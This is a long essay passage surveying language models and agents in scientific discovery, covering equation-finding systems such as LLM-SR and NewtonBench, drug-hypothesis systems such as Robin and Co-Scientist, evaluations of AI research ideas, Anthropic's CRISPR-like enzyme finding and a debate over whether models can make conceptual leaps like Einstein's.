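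A different experiment quickly distinguishes gravity from the spring-like force. If the planet starts at rest at distance 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force. After 0.4 units of time, its distances from the centre under the two forces differ by about 0.14. Yuan and Liu prove that, for a broad class of systems, a law can be recovered to any accuracy only if some permitted experiment distinguishes it from every rival. A program can therefore correctly predict all the data it is shown and still have the wrong law, however good its learning method.

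Vafa's transformer got the shape of the force wrong even though its training data contained enough information to rule out a spring-like law. The training orbits ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Under a spring-like force, all the planets in a system would take the same time to complete an orbit, but their orbital periods clearly differed. However, predicting the next position did not require the network to represent the correct law in a form it could reuse.

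The same predictions can even come from something simpler than an ellipse. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts two models that predict where a planet will appear in the sky. One fits a smooth curve to the recorded angles. The other stores the orbit's period, eccentricity and orientation and calculates the angles from them. Both can fit the record closely, but only the second contains a quantity for eccentricity and gives us reason to expect accurate predictions long after the record ends.

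Accurate prediction therefore shows that a program has captured a regularity in the kind of motion it was tested on. It is weak evidence that the program has found any particular concept, because a program could predict accurately by fitting smooth curves, fitting ellipses or calculating forces. Better evidence comes from cases where these methods would give different predictions, such as a planet that starts from rest, a star with a different mass, or a third body that pulls on the other two.

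Uranus was such a case, because Neptune was pulling on it. A program that stored only ellipses could have adjusted the planet's ellipse to fit the latest positions, and its short-term predictions might have stayed good. A program that calculated forces would have found the size and direction of a small unexplained acceleration at each date. Adams and Le Verrier needed that kind of information to work out where Neptune was.

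## Language models that propose equations

The formula searches described so far make little use of what the data columns measure. AI Feynman uses the units, but PySR returns the same formula with a different label if someone renames velocity "temperature". A language model can use the names, so if its prompt describes the columns as the time, position and velocity of a damped oscillator, it can propose the terms that physicists usually include in the equation for one.

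### How LLM-SR works

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, write each equation as a short Python program. One of their test problems is an invented oscillator whose acceleration is

F·sin(ωt) − αv³ − βxv − δx·exp(γx),

where t is time, x is position, v is velocity and the other letters are constants. LLM-SR looks for this formula by repeating five steps:

1. **Prompt.** The language model receives a description of the problem and its variables, the code that will score its answers, and examples of earlier equations. The first example is a plain linear formula.
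2. **Propose.** The model writes four programs. Each is a skeleton, which fixes the form of the equation but leaves placeholders for the constants.
3. **Fit.** A standard numerical optimiser finds the best constants for each skeleton, and LLM-SR scores the result by its remaining error.
4. **Store.** Programs that beat the current best join a pool. The pool has several separate groups, like PySR's populations.
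5. **Choose examples.** LLM-SR draws two programs from one group, favouring accurate and short ones, and puts them into the next prompt.

A skeleton for the oscillator might look like this:

```
def equation(t, x, v, params):
    driving = params[0] * sin(params[1] * t)
    damping = -params[2] * v**3
    restoring = -params[3] * x
    return driving + damping + restoring
```

The language model replaces the random changes of an evolutionary search with educated guesses, but it still needs the rest of the loop. On a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1, LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 had an error of 0.0000002 on this oscillator. The error rose to 0.10 without repeated refinement, and to 0.38 when the model had to write the constants itself. Removing the problem description also made the results considerably worse.

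PySR's error on the same data was 0.0002, after more than two million iterations compared with about 2,500 for LLM-SR. The gap was much wider for a problem about bacterial growth. Under conditions outside the range of the training data, PySR did no better than predicting the average, while the better version of LLM-SR had an error of 0.004. Biologists usually write the growth rate as a product of separate factors for crowding, food, temperature and acidity. Shojaee and colleagues changed two of the factors but kept the product, so a model trained on text about bacterial growth had an advantage. A tendency to propose products would have been a disadvantage if the true law had not been one.

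Other systems give the language model a smaller role. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), the model chooses which variables, operators and formula lengths to try, and PySR searches for the equation. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that first runs tools to find physical structure in the data, much as AI Feynman tests for symmetries.

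### Recall instead of discovery

A language model given columns named "reduced Planck constant", "angular frequency" and "photon energy" can write E = ħω without using the data, because the equation was in its training data. This makes the standard physics equations nearly useless for testing language models. LLM-SR reached low errors on them in fewer than 20 iterations, which its developers took as a sign that the model was reciting memorized equations.

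*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent models from succeeding by recalling memorized equations. Of its 239 problems, 111 are known physics equations solved for a different variable. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, normally gives the force, but solving it for distance gives r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. The rate of a chemical reaction, for example, might depend on a familiar term proportional to the concentration A and an invented term, kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

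| Problems | Number | Best exact recovery | Best without any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics equations | 111 | 31.5% | 7.2% |
| Invented terms, chemistry | 36 | 11.1% | 0% |
| Invented terms, biology | 24 | 25.3% | 0% |
| Invented terms, physics | 43 | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Invented terms, materials | 25 | 28.1% | 0% |

"Exact recovery" ignores the values of the constants. The language models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and a small version of Llama 3.1, all far behind current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparison with the original equations is still useful. Averaged over all methods and models, the rearranged equations were substantially harder than originals of the same length, even when they had 15 nodes or fewer. Rearranging an equation leaves the physics unchanged, so the models probably did better on the originals because they had seen the usual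 form. But the test's designers also removed rearranged problems that a model could solve without data, which would have widened the gap.

*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a later method that did better than earlier ones on the problems that include invented terms. It reports average ranks, which are not comparable with the percentages above.

### Changing the laws of physics

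Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) object in *NewtonBench* that rearranging an equation does not prevent recall, since a model can remember the usual law and do the algebra. They instead altered the operators and exponents in 12 laws, such as gravitation and the refraction of light, to make 108 new ones. In one of these, gravity might weaken with r^1.5 instead of r².

The model also has to collect its own data. In the simplest setting, it chooses two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the force. In the two harder settings, the law is part of a larger system, such as a body in orbit, and the model has to infer the law using other equations given in the prompt. With three settings for each law, there are 324 tasks.

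In 2025 the best model, GPT-5, recovered 72.9 per cent of the laws. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reported scores for three lighter models, with and without a system called EpiCompass. EpiCompass records every hypothesis and the results for and against it, and makes the model review this record before it submits an answer.

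| Model | Easiest tasks | Hardest tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 92.4% | 29.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.1% | 3.7% | 46.6% |
| The same with EpiCompass | 92.6% | 11.1% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| The same with EpiCompass | 90.7% | 17.6% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.4% | 12.5% | 66.5% |
| The same with EpiCompass | 94.4% | 16.7% | 72.1% |

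None of the 2026 models in the table is a flagship, so the table gives little evidence of how well the strongest current systems would do. It does show that performance depends heavily on keeping track of evidence. Yu and colleagues sorted the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by cause. In 25.1 per cent of all runs, the model misread or made up experimental results. In 16.9 per cent it explored too few kinds of hypothesis, and in 15.7 per cent it kept a hypothesis after acknowledging evidence against it. EpiCompass reduced these to 19.8, 14.8 and 9.5 per cent, so it helped least with getting the model to explore more kinds of hypothesis.

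The 2025 tests had revealed two other weaknesses. Random errors of only 0.0001 in the measurements lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13 to 15 per cent. Access to a tool for running code helped weak models but slightly hurt strong ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the strong models used the code to refine an early guess instead of looking for a better one, though they describe the evidence as only suggestive.

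NewtonBench tests only for new formulas. As *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the relevant variables in every task are already known.

### Recent models on less familiar laws

A different test gives more informative scores for the stronger models of 2026. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. Before supplying any data, they asked 14 models to write the best published formula for each problem, given the names of its variables. All 14 models could do this for 11 of the problems, and none could for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44.1 per cent.

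Huang and colleagues then altered each published formula, usually by adding terms, and let the models query a simulator that followed the altered law. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42 per cent of the problems. It did so in 39 per cent of the 46 problems whose published formula no model could recall, so memory explains little of its success. Most other models did much worse, averaging about 12 per cent. On a variant of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a substance, all 14 models found the familiar part, but none found everything the researchers had added.

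Another part of the test used real data and had no hidden answer. GPT-6's formulas predicted new data better than the best published formula on 59 per cent of the 46 unfamiliar problems, but some of the well-fitting formulas made no scientific sense. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance (a sharp peak in the response) that does not exist. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem, the better-fitting formula was also the more scientifically valid one only 53.6 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

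### Hidden objects and unassigned questions

All these tests supply the variables. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 simulated worlds in which the model places test particles, watches them move and has to explain the motion in both words and code. Some worlds contain invisible particles, and others have an extra dimension or forces that change over time. To pass, an answer must predict new motions to within 10 per cent and score at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation.

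Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five. GPT-5.5 predicted the motions more accurately but passed fewer worlds, 36.4 per cent within five attempts. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on one law early and then adjust the numbers in it. The strongest models consistently failed in the worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible matter. To explain those worlds, they would have had to introduce a latent variable or a new kind of object. Both models have since been replaced by stronger ones, for which this result may not hold.

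In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also gave the models no question to answer. They put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and invited them to explore, without mentioning that a law of physics might be different. In one room, a hidden force drives a red ball north, and pushing any object pauses the force for ten units of time. GPT-6-Astra was holding a different ball when it saw the red one start moving. It dropped its planned experiment and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

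GPT-6-Astra was the only one of the 12 models to find the altered law and support it with experiments, which it did in 16.7 per cent of its runs. When the researchers told it to look for a law and added a clue, its rate rose only to 28.6 per cent, so noticing the anomaly was just part of the difficulty. The comparison between models is less certain, because the judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, and may have preferred reports written in GPT-6-Astra's style. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but the judge rejected the evidence in every one of its reports.

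### A formula for water waves

*How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026) describes a problem whose answer, unlike those in simulated worlds, nobody knew beforehand. Waves on deep water exchange energy when they meet. A program could calculate the strength of the interaction for any permitted set of frequencies, but there was no formula that worked for an arbitrary number of waves.

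In March 2026 a researcher gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a guess for the case in which two waves have wavenumbers that point the opposite way to the rest. Leaving out a common factor, the guess for five waves is β⁴, where β is the smaller of those two waves' frequencies, ignoring signs. It works for some frequencies and fails badly for others. Suppose the two waves have frequencies −4 and −5, and the others have 1, 2 and 6. Then β² = 16, and the guess gives 16² = 256. The correct value is

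16² − (16 − 1²)² − (16 − 2²)² + (16 − 1² − 2²)² = 256 − 225 − 144 + 121 = 8.

The formula subtracts a term for each of the other waves, adds one back for each pair, and so on. It drops any term whose bracket would be negative, so the wave with frequency 6 contributes nothing here. The agent found this pattern after two more prompts, one to drop the assumptions behind the guess and one to find a formula for the cases that failed. The formula also gives the volume of a slice through a box whose sides are the squared frequencies, a shape the physicists named the hydrotope.

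Zhou and colleagues gave the problem to six agents under three sets of instructions before the formula was public, so the agents could not have recalled the published formula. Fifteen of the 18 runs found a correct formula for some range of frequencies, but only four found the one that covers them all. Most of the others failed to combine their partial formulas or did not test them widely enough. The researchers then set up teams in which a lead agent checked the work of two others. Both teams found the full formula without a hint. None of the six agents working alone had done so without a hint, but the teams also used more computing. The same arrangement produced a previously unknown formula for six waves, three of which point the opposite way from the others. This formula passed 140 exact tests but has not yet been proved.

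Ordinary symbolic regression failed on this problem, as did versions assisted by a language model. One likely reason is that the general formula sums a term for every subset of the waves. A few lines of code can express this sum, but a standard formula tree has a fixed list of inputs, so each number of waves would need its own tree, and the trees would grow rapidly as waves were added.

### Where the terms come from

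The wave formula was new to science and much harder to find than the product in the cell-division equation. But its inputs are frequencies that the researchers supplied, and its method of adding and subtracting overlapping pieces is standard in mathematics.

Language models introduce terms that are not in the data. LLM-SR's programs for the oscillators divided the acceleration into a driving force, a damping force and a restoring force, although the table had no columns for them. These are derived quantities whose names and usual forms come from physics textbooks. Such borrowing can introduce errors, as with the resonance in the nuclear formula. Resonances are common in nuclear physics, but the data did not contain one.

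A language model can start from a familiar idea, such as damping, and look for numbers that fit it, whereas with conductance BACON found the numbers first and people supplied the idea. Starting from an idea makes the search much faster when the right one is already in the literature, but helps less when it is missing. Tests such as NewtonBench cannot measure that second case well, because their designers built the hidden laws by altering known ones.

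## Language models that propose hypotheses and research ideas

Most hypotheses in biology and medicine are sentences rather than formulas. "This glaucoma drug would slow that form of blindness" has no constants to fit, and no program can score it against a table of data. But if the drug and the disease already have names, the hypothesis resembles a new formula because it makes a new claim in terms that someone else supplied.

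Such links can be valuable. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks a protein called BRAF. Biologists understood how the drug worked by 2010, but nobody noticed that the same action protects hearing until a large screening experiment ten years later. A system that reads all the scientific literature might have made the connection sooner.

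### Robin and a drug for blindness

Ghareeb and colleagues built Robin at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. Like most systems of this kind, it reads the literature, generates candidates, ranks them and revises them after an experiment. They tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness:

1. Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, each with a laboratory test.
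2. A language model compared the proposals in pairs. The winner concerned a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows debris, and the idea was to make these cells swallow more.
3. Robin reviewed about 400 papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might do this, and ranked them in the same way.
4. Scientists tested the top five on cells in a dish.
5. Robin analysed the data and proposed more drugs, of which the scientists tested ten.

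One of the first five, Y-27632, blocks the enzyme rho kinase, and it worked. In the second round Robin proposed ripasudil, another rho kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the swallowing 7.5-fold. A human analysis also found an increase, but of 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues note that analysing this kind of data requires judgement calls, such as which cells to exclude, and that Robin's analyses can vary from run to run.

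Robin's developers state that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry age-related macular degeneration. But other researchers had suggested rho kinase blockers, the class of drugs that includes ripasudil, for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow into the retina. One paper that Robin retrieved had already shown that another of these blockers, Y-27632, makes retinal pigment epithelium cells from human donors engulf material more efficiently. Robin connected that finding to the dry form and then proposed ripasudil.

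A less predictable result came from a follow-up experiment that Robin suggested, in which treating cells with Y-27632 tripled the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. This could point to a new drug target, but the gene and its function were already known, and it is not yet clear whether the change is specific to Y-27632.

### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a larger system that Google built on its Gemini 2.0 models. Separate agents write hypotheses, criticise them, merge similar ones and improve the best. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Two hypotheses meet in a simulated debate, a language model picks the winner, and the winner takes rating points from the loser. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating A should beat one with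 rating B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76 per cent of the time. An upset moves more points than an expected result.

Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's own judge rated hypotheses written later in a run higher than earlier ones, so the system got better by its own measure. Human experts also compared its answers with those of three ordinary language models on 11 problems. They liked Co-Scientist best, but its average rank was 2.36. The average across four entrants is always 2.5, so this was a narrow win on a small sample.

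The laboratory results are more informative. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. For acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists chose five drugs from its top 30 suggestions to test on cells, and three worked. The most potent was binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma. Using it for leukaemia was not a new idea, since patients had received it in an earlier trial with limited success. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in treatment, which the cell experiments could not test. The success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many drugs would have worked if the oncologists had chosen them without Co-Scientist.

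The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, had an effect. The table gives the concentration needed to halve the cells' viability, so a lower number means a more potent drug.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 |
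| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines needed more of the drug than the control cells did, so a dose that killed those two lines would probably harm healthy cells first. Other researchers had already explored the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in this leukaemia, though not with this drug. Co-Scientist found that earlier work and rated its own idea as moderately novel, which seems about right.

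It also proposed seven drug combinations. Five were synergistic in one leukaemia cell line, meaning the drugs had a larger combined effect than expected from their separate effects. Only two were synergistic in both cell lines tested.

In a separate project on liver scarring, Co-Scientist suggested three targets among the proteins that control which genes are active. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. It blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases, and laboratories had been testing other compounds that block them on scar-forming liver cells since the late 1990s.

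*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* rightly concludes only that, in the leukaemia work, experts guided a system to candidates that then had some support in cell experiments. The candidates are all new links between existing drugs, proteins and diseases.

### A mechanism the microbiologists already knew

Co-Scientist's best-known result is a hypothesis about how cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. cf-PICIs build their own capsid, the shell that holds the DNA, but it was unclear how they get into all the species in which they occur. A team at Imperial College London had found the answer but not yet published it when they gave Co-Scientist the question and some brief background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the same as the team's finding, that cf-PICIs attach themselves to the tails of different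 phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, so using different tails lets cf-PICIs enter different species.

This is a better rediscovery test than most, because the full answer was not in print for the model to memorise, although much of it was. In 2023 some of the same microbiologists published a paper whose title says that these elements steal only the tails of phages to spread. The unpublished part was that the tails can come from phages of different species. People also chose the question already knowing that it had a neat answer, an advantage the original researchers lacked.

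Unlike a drug suggestion, the hypothesis describes a process nobody had observed directly. In that respect it resembles a latent variable. But capsids, tails and host ranges were all standard concepts, and the hypothesis was new only in how it connected them.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

A few successes cannot show how good a system's ideas usually are, because the people who report them choose which ideas to test. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran a controlled comparison that built on their 2024 study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that develops language models. In that earlier study, some researchers wrote project ideas, and others rated these and a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. The model's ideas scored higher for novelty.

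According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the 2024 system retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now a very old model.

For the 2025 study, Si and colleagues recruited researchers to carry the ideas out. They assigned each person an idea at random within a preferred topic, and 43 people finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI one. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. Scores run from 1 to 10:

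| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their whole lead, and their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on all four measures. It is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse. If each review counts separately, the final difference is significant for every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent. If each project counts once, none of the final differences is significant.

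The people with AI ideas worked 94 hours on average, against 113 for the other group. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because reviewers rated both groups almost identically for the quality of their code and for how faithfully they had followed the idea. Si and colleagues also checked that the changes people made along the way didn't alter the core methods.

I suspect the ranking is part of the explanation. Suppose a judge's score is an idea's true quality plus an error, and the two vary equally across ideas. Then, on average, half of a top-scoring idea's lead over the average idea is error. Choosing the best of thousands increases both the lead and the error. If the features that raised the ranking model's scores also impressed the human reviewers, the reviewers would overrate the same ideas, and the error would become apparent only when someone tried them.

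Modern models would probably produce better ideas, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The weakness in the judging method is more lasting. Scores given before the experiments correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards in most cases, and AI ideas that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting once tested. This is a problem for any system that ranks thousands of hypotheses to choose a few to test.

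It also makes the early finding about novelty hard to use. An idea can score highly for novelty because nobody has tried it, and a common reason nobody has tried an idea is that it would not work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a different problem with automated judges, that language models reviewing papers pay too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty. A tournament with such a judge could eliminate the unusual ideas first.

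Robin and Co-Scientist partly avoid these problems because laboratory results determine which of their proposed drugs are kept. But experiments are slow, whereas a computer can check a formal mathematical proof almost instantly. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that hypotheses are now abundant and the difficult part is checking them.

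### How recent models handle research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested much newer models on tasks from its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, which they grade by the standards they apply to human staff. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

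Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the top two on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These tasks cover a small organisation's daily work, so they don't directly test whether a model could invent a concept. But the results suggest that high benchmark scores don't reliably predict performance on ordinary work. Research ideas are hard to grade, and Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade.

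### Anthropic's 950 agents

The strongest candidate for something more than a new link came from a search of DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. It says Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, as a strange run of repeats in DNA, and later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

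*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the search. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

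The result came from a side investigation, in which an agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a phage and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic named the arrangement ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. ART consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat, and lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

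Laboratory tests showed that the phage's repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8 per cent of its RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function, though nobody knows what it is. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs.

Biologists raised two main objections, one of which was about priority. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude; the company denies this. If the agents worked independently, they still showed that they could find the pattern, even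 if they came second. A leak would be an unusual case of contamination, because checking the published literature could not have revealed it.

The other objection is about the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The article also questions the way AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than tools like microscopes. On this view, many people produce knowledge together using a growing collection of instruments, so it makes little sense to credit one of the instruments.

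Part of this is clearly right, since other scientists had sequenced the DNA and described the enzymes, and people ran the laboratory tests. But a microscope is a poor comparison for an agent that departed from its plan to examine something odd. Human discoverers also depend on other people's data, and we still credit them. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman reject the view that only a being with capacities such as self-awareness or general understanding can make a discovery. They think discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge. By that standard, the agents closed one gap by finding that such an arrangement exists (unless Mestre's team had already found this), but left the larger gap open.

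ART does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of novelty. It is more than a link between two named things, because it picks out a class of objects that had no published name, and biologists can now look for more of them. In this respect it resembles a derived quantity. It is not yet a latent variable, because every part of its definition is visible in the DNA and nothing hidden has been inferred to explain it.

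The history of CRISPR shows what is missing. Japanese researchers described the repeats in 1987 without knowing what they were for. In 2005 several groups noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, and in 2007 experiments showed that bacteria become immune to a virus by adding pieces of its DNA between the repeats. The new concept was that bacteria keep an inherited record of past infections, which nobody could have inferred from the repeats alone. The agents had one advantage over the 1987 researchers, because they already knew from CRISPR that repeats beside an unusual enzyme were worth investigating.

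## Whether language models can make conceptual leaps

The agents that found ART could compare it with CRISPR, but a new framework has no such precedent. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models cannot produce such a framework. His test case is whether an AI with Einstein's knowledge could have invented general relativity.

### Zahavy's argument

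The word "jump" comes from a 1952 letter in which Einstein drew a diagram of discovery for his friend Maurice Solovine. Logic leads down from a theory's axioms to its predictions, but only an intuitive jump leads up from experience to the axioms. Zahavy combines this picture with three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. The discovery of Neptune illustrates them:

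| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Planets attract one another, and there is a planet beyond Uranus | Uranus strays from its expected path |
| Induction | Many pairs of bodies, and how each pair moves | Bodies attract one another |
| Abduction | Planets attract one another, and Uranus strays from its expected path | There is a planet beyond Uranus |

The argument has four steps:

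1. Induction cannot explain general relativity, because Einstein had almost no data that conflicted with Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed it on Vulcan. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to reduce.
2. Deduction cannot explain it either, because deduction starts from axioms and so cannot supply them.
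3. Einstein must therefore have used abduction. He imagined a physicist in a sealed elevator that accelerates through empty space. Objects released inside reach the floor together, just as they would on Earth, and he concluded that acceleration and gravity are the same phenomenon. Zahavy calls this "manipulative abduction" and thinks it depended on imagining physical sensations.
4. Language models know the language of physics but have never experienced what it describes, so they cannot make this kind of jump.

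Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and could notice that a constant speed of light is incompatible with Newton's absolute time. He also says current systems could in theory have found the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann wrongly rejected nearly correct equations in 1913. To address the limits he does see, he proposes world models such as Google's Genie, in which an agent can act inside a simulation and, for example, cut the elevator's cable.

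### What Einstein had to work with

The first step is right about prediction errors, which would have favoured Vulcan or Hall's adjusted exponent over curved spacetime.

But Einstein did have a relevant fact, which was the equal rate of fall itself. In Newton's theory, a body's acceleration a under gravity of strength g is

a = (m_g / m_i) · g,

where m_g and m_i are the two measures of mass that AI-Newton found to be equivalent, one from gravity's pull and one from resistance to acceleration. Bodies fall at the same rate only if m_g/m_i is the same for all of them. Newton's theory allows this but gives no reason for it. In the accelerating elevator, no reason is needed, because the objects float freely while the floor comes up to meet them. The equality was therefore a clue even though it produced no prediction error.

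Einstein also had a conflict between theories to work from. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A program scored on whether its theories agree with one another would have registered a large error. Data helped him choose between candidate theories too. He abandoned his 1913 draft partly because it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. The first step therefore rules out only programs that do nothing but fit observations.

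The second step is true by definition, but what counts as an axiom depends on where the theorist starts. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, summarise a public reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who points to a later derivation by Richard Feynman. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless particle called the graviton carries gravity, and reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. This is a limited reply to a claim about 1915, because quantum field theory did not exist then and needed conceptual leaps of its own. But it does show that Einstein's equations can be reached without his elevator thought experiment.

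A program can guess axioms instead of deducing them, then deduce what follows, as AI-Noether did when it recovered a missing law of gravitation. AI-Noether could not introduce a new term, but that limit came from the algebra it used, so we can infer little from it about language models.

### Whether a leap needs a body

Zahavy's third step needs more than abduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. The limit he claims is on explanations that have no precedent in language. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls this limit debatable because laboratories have confirmed some hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist, but those hypotheses connected existing drugs, proteins and parts of viruses.

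Balani and Panda offer a better counterexample. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges radiation energy only in units of E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a new constant. The idea came from his mathematics, in which he counted the ways of sharing energy among oscillators, and not from imagining himself inside a physical system.

Their account of Planck's motive is less reliable. They say he acted because classical physics predicted infinite energy at high frequencies, but that problem became prominent only some years later. In October 1900 Planck learned of new measurements that contradicted the accepted formula for radiation, and he found another formula that fitted them. He then looked for a derivation and found one only by dividing the energy into units. Finding the formula resembles symbolic regression. The conceptual change came during the derivation, when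 he asked what would have to be true for the formula to hold.

Balani and Panda think that language models lack something else, a physical penalty that grows with the size of an error until the system gives up the rule behind it. They cite tests in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters got every question right on familiar tasks and 17 per cent right on unfamiliar ones, while the spread of its predicted probabilities barely changed. This is evidence that the model was poor at recognising its own uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a system needs such a penalty to give up a rule. An agent that keeps working until its answer passes a test also uses more computation when it is wrong, and that may be enough pressure to make it give up a rule.

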